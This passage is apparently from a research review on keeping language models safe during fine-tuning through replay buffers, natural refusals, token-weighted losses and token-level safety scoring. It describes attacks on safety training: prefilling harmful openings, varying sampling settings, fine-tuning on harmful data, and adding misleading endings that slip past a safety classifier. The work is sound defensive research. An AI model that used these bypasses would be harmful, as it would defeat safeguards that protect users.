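Answers also vary in length, which complicates balancing. In a classifier's buffer, each example contributes one label to the loss. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado average the replay loss over all the response tokens in a batch, so a long answer counts for more than a short one. If a buffer has 250 refusals of 20 tokens each and 250 helpful answers of 200 tokens each, the refusals supply only 9% of the tokens, although they are half of the examples. Averaging within each example first would give every answer the same weight.

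A classifier's mistakes all lower its accuracy, but a safety replay buffer has to limit both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Reducing one error often increases the other. For example, replaying stored refusals can make a model refuse most harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A rule that selects examples by comparing only the requests can't manage this trade-off, because it ignores whether the stored response refuses or helps.

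### Fixed refusals and natural answers

Most work on diverse safety data concerns the requests, but *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* examines the diversity of the answers. It tested two safety-trained models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions from BeaverTails. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to the harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most common opening accounted for over 20% of responses to harmful instructions. For harmless instructions, the most common opening accounted for only about 1%.

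The team suspected that a model learns a fixed refusal with little connection to the request. To test this, they trained a model to respond to harmful instructions with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a natural answer written for each request. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence about equally fast, reproducing either one almost perfectly within roughly 100 steps, even for harmful requests it hadn't trained on.

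It never matched the natural answers nearly as closely. That part of the comparison is less informative because the test measured shared wording, so a good answer in different words gets a low score.

The team also measured how strongly each kind of answer would change Llama-3-8B's output layer. The last column compares the direction of that change with the direction for the fixed refusal.

| Answer | Loss | Gradient norm | Cosine with fixed refusal |
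|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed string | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural answer | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

A loss of 6.74 per token corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.1%, and a loss of 1.23 to about 29%. The natural answers were much closer to what the model would already write, so training on them required a smaller change. However, these measurements cover only four requests, and part of the difference may come from length, because the gradients of many tokens partly cancel out.

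#### How long the safety training lasts

The team's method, naturalness-enhanced safety targets (NEST), trains a model on answers that explain what is wrong with each request. To test it, they trained each of three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on 10,000 more harmless instructions without replay. The table shows the share of harmful responses to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the proportion of safe responses that remained after the further training.

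| Model and source of harmful requests | Answers | After safety training | After further training | Safe responses remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SorryBench | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B, SorryBench | Natural | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do-Not-Answer | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do-Not-Answer | Natural | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
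| Llama-3-8B, BeaverTails | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, BeaverTails | Natural | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% |

Natural answers did better in every row, but the final rates of harmful answers are still very high. A Mistral model that gives harmful answers to 70.1% of harmful requests is unsafe, so natural answers don't remove the need for replay.

The evidence that natural answers make safety training last longer than fixed refusals do is weaker than it looks from the final figures. On Mistral, the gap between the two was 13 points before the further training and 16 points after it, so most of it came from better safety at the start. Harmful responses rose by 62.6 points with fixed refusals and 59.6 with natural answers. On Qwen, they rose more with natural answers, by 29.9 points compared with 25.6. Natural answers do better on all three models only when retention is measured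 as the proportion of safe responses that remain.

Much of the benefit may also come from dropping the fixed phrases. The team tried responses that ordinary chat models gave to the same requests without being asked to explain the harm. After further training, Mistral's harmful response rate was 73.2% with these responses, compared with 70.1% with NEST and 86.5% with fixed refusals. On the other two models, too, these responses closed more than half of the gap between fixed refusals and NEST.

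NEST's results didn't come from more frequent refusals. On Llama, the over-refusal rate on XSTest was 9.6% with natural answers and 9.2% with fixed refusals. Explanations could still leak dangerous information. The share of responses with highly specific harmful details was 5.2% with natural answers and 4.0% with fixed refusals, a difference of six responses, which may be due to chance.

#### Natural or diverse?

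NEST's answers are more varied than fixed refusals, more probable under the original model, more closely tied to the request, and longer. The Llama models' refusals averaged 71 words after training on natural answers and 17 after training on fixed refusals. The experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

One test trained Alpaca-7B to prefer safe responses from a pool it had written, and compared ways of choosing those responses. With random safe responses, the harmful response rate was 11.9% at first and 61.0% after further training. The rates were 14.8% and 58.6% with the most probable safe responses, and 12.9% and 65.8% with the least probable. Random choice was best at first and the most probable responses were best later, but the differences are small and have no error bars. None of the selection rules aimed for diversity.

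If a model already begins half its refusals with the same words, those refusals are highly probable but not diverse, and replaying them changes the model little. Replacing them with varied explanations would be new safety training, which might make refusals more durable but could also have side effects. The team didn't test NEST's answers in a replay buffer.

#### Recognising harm and refusing

The study also suggests that recognising a harmful request is easier for a model than responding to it safely. The team trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using Llama-3-8B's internal activity before the model began to respond. The classifier was about 99.7% accurate, even for the base model, which gave unsafe responses to 92.5% of the harmful requests. However, the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the classifier may have picked up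 on differences in style.

### Why the first few tokens matter most

Fixed refusals work at all because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects everything after it. For a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\cdot P(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.1% and the rest would follow with a probability of 90%. The harmful answer is then very unlikely, but only because of its first token. If anything makes the model start that way, the rest will probably follow.

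*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) shows that safety training relies heavily on the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has no safety training, normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead gave the chat version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

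Fine-tuning can break the shortcut very quickly. Six updates on harmful examples raised the chat model's ASR from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most. The team therefore designed a loss that limits changes to those tokens. It multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position $t$ by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{P_{\theta}(y_t)}\right)$$

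Here $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and both probabilities depend on the request and the earlier tokens. The weight $w_t$ starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more probable than it was originally. The team set $\beta_t$ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and to 0.1 from the sixth token on. Once a token has become ten times as probable, its weight is therefore 0.02 near the start of the answer but 0.89 later on. (The first token has a $\beta_t$ of 0.5, which gives 0.48.)

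After fine-tuning on chat summaries, the attack success rate (ASR) was 3.2% with this loss and 23.4% without it, and the summaries were nearly as good. After fine-tuning on maths, the loss reduced the ASR from 3.3% to 2.0% but also reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

This may explain why 50 stored refusals can protect a model almost as well as 250. If replay works mainly by keeping a few opening words probable, almost any refusals will be enough, whatever crime they are about. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) is based on a similar view of safety training. It identifies 50 tokens on which a safety-trained model and its base version differ most, and aims to protect them during fine-tuning.

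#### Refusals that start later

Safety training can extend past the opening words of a response. Qi and colleagues made 256 "recovery" examples, in which a response begins with part of a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal. After training on these, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a five-token harmful opening only 2.8% of the time. It also lost less of its safety in later fine-tuning on harmless data. Comparing requests would not detect the variety that recovery examples add, since the request can be exactly the same.

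However, recovery examples had mixed results when NEST applied the same recipe to base models. On Llama-3-8B with natural answers, the harmful response rate immediately after safety training was 63.8% with recovery examples and 35.1% without them. On Mistral with fixed refusals, the examples lowered the rate from 23.9% to 15.7%. A model that already refuses reliably may be able to learn from a harmful opening without imitating it, while a base model may also learn to write the opening.

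*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why ordinary safety training changes mainly the early tokens, but this effect isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training at token positions 20 to 100.

### When safety changes partway through an answer

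A classifier's label is right or wrong as a whole, but a generated answer can be safe in one sentence and dangerous in the next. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is based on this difference. It gives the example of a response that refuses to help attack a database, then gives harmful advice, then refuses again. If the trainer labels the whole response safe, the model learns the harmful advice, but if the trainer labels it unsafe and drops it, the model learns nothing from the refusals.

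The team instead scores the response as it unfolds. They show a safety classifier such as Llama Guard the first few words, then a few more, and so on, and record each time how strongly it favours "safe" over "unsafe":

$$V_t=\sigma\big(\text{logit}_{\text{safe}}-\text{logit}_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

The loss for each token then combines imitation with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

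$$V_t\cdot \mathrm{CE}+(1-V_t)\,\lambda\cdot \mathrm{KL}$$

CE is the usual cross-entropy, KL measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model mostly learns to reproduce the text where $V_t$ is 0.9 and mostly stays as it was where $V_t$ is 0.1.

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on harmful data alone, and separately on a 9:1:1 mixture of maths, harmful and safe examples. The table gives the share of safe responses on AdvBench.

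| Method | Safe, all harmful data | Safe, mixture | Maths accuracy, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.3% | 89.5% | 35.0% |
| Drop examples that the classifier flags | 79.2% | 94.2% | 35.6% |
| Limit changes to the first five tokens | 51.5% | 77.5% | 8.0% |
| Score each part of the response | 89.4% | 97.5% | 35.1% |

Scoring parts of responses helped most when all the data was harmful. When the data also included safe examples, those examples accounted for most of the safety. Ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture already produced 89.5% safe responses, and dropping whole examples raised that to 94.2%, so scoring parts of responses added only 3.3 points.

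However, filtering whole examples is easier to fool. When the team added a reassuring but misleading ending to every harmful answer, the classifier missed 34% of them, up from 3%. The share of safe responses from the model trained on the filtered data then fell from 79.2% to 14.8%.

Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of a response did badly here, especially in maths, although Qi and colleagues had found only a modest loss of performance with a larger model. The approach also fails when a harmful answer starts with a long, harmless introduction, because the dangerous part comes after the protected tokens. The first tokens matter most in models' usual responses, but a determined attacker can choose a different kind of response.

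Peng and colleagues applied the scores to customers' data, but a trainer could also use them to check a replay buffer. An example with a single safety label may contain a polite refusal followed by most of the forbidden instructions, and replaying it on every pass would teach the model to respond the same way. The model's internal activity might help with the scoring, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's recognition of harm grows stronger as a harmful response continues.

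### Test requests designed to evade training

Image benchmarks usually draw their test images from the same source as their training images. But people looking for harmful answers from a language model search for requests that its training missed, and they can keep trying. If the model has an independent 99% chance of refusing each new wording, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

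Sometimes a model will answer a harmful question it usually refuses, even when the wording stays the same. Qi and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat the same harmful questions repeatedly, varying only the settings that control how randomly it picks tokens. The model gave harmful answers to 54.9% of the questions on a test where it otherwise refused nearly all of them. After training on recovery examples, the rate was 11.3%.

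A low average attack success rate can therefore hide a gap that an attacker would soon find. This is a good argument for diversity, but replay experiments rarely test it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used fixed requests and left optimised attacks and longer conversations to future work. Pham and colleagues included disguised requests, but these were written in advance and so couldn't be adapted to the model.

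*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* attributes over-refusal to harmless requests that look like attacks because they use the same disguises, such as role-play or hypothetical framing. If the only disguised requests in a replay buffer are harmful, the model could learn to treat the disguise itself as a reason to refuse.

### Storage is cheap, training isn't

Continual learning research usually assumes that memory is scarce. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, note that many image benchmarks allow only 20 stored examples per class, about 4% of the training data. At the cloud prices they compare, a terabyte of storage costs less than $25 a month, while a machine with eight A100 GPUs can cost over $30 an hour.

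At two kilobytes each, 10,000 safety examples take up only 20 megabytes, so a developer can keep the whole pool unless privacy rules or licences prevent it. The main limits on replay are the share of each training run that can go to safety examples and the amount of over-refusal users will accept.

More replay can also make learning harder. Cho and colleagues found that image classifiers with larger replay buffers forgot less but learned new classes less well. In safety replay, Fang and colleagues found that a 10% share of safety examples was enough, and other teams found that over-refusal increased as they added more safety examples.

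These limits change the selection problem, because a developer who keeps the whole pool doesn't have to choose the right examples the first time. If the developer went through a pool of 10,000 examples in random order, replaying 500 per update, every example would be used once in 20 updates. A rare category might still be missing from any one update, but it would appear in another.

### What a diversity measure would have to cover

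Distance between embeddings mostly reflects how much requests differ in topic. A full measure of diversity for safety buffers would cover at least six properties, and researchers have tested some of these far more than others.

| Property | Tested? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Yes | Pham and colleagues balanced harm categories and found small gains, mainly in small buffers |
| Phrasing | Partly | Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained only on questions complied more often with harmful instructions, but they were teaching refusals, not replaying them |
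| Language | No | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned on German summaries, but their additional safety tests were in English |
| Conversation length | No | The main replay comparisons use single requests |
| Closeness to the line between harmful and harmless | Partly | Fang and colleagues gained a lot from revised hard cases, and changing the share of harmless look-alikes affected over-refusal |
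| Form of answer | Partly | NEST's natural answers improved safety training, but nobody has compared them with fixed refusals in a replay buffer |

A single distance measure can't handle all six. Embeddings designed for several languages place translations close together, so a rule that avoids similar examples would treat a German version of an English request as a duplicate, even though a model that refuses only in English needs both versions among its replay examples.

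Examples near the line between harmful and harmless have a similar problem. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" share most of their words, but they may need different answers. A filter that removes near-copies could discard one of them, even though the contrast between them teaches the model where the line is. Comparing gradients would work better, because a refusal and a helpful answer change the model's weights in different directions even when the requests are nearly the same. But this method also makes wrongly labelled examples look valuable.

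A small buffer cannot cover every combination of properties. With 14 topics, three kinds of phrasing, five languages, three conversation lengths, acceptable and unacceptable requests, and two forms of answer, there are 2,520 combinations, about five times as many as a buffer of 500 can hold. A trainer could instead represent each property well on its own, for instance with about 100 examples in each language, and leave the combinations to chance. Even this requires a pool that already contains enough variety, because a selection rule cannot find German conversations in a collection of single English requests.
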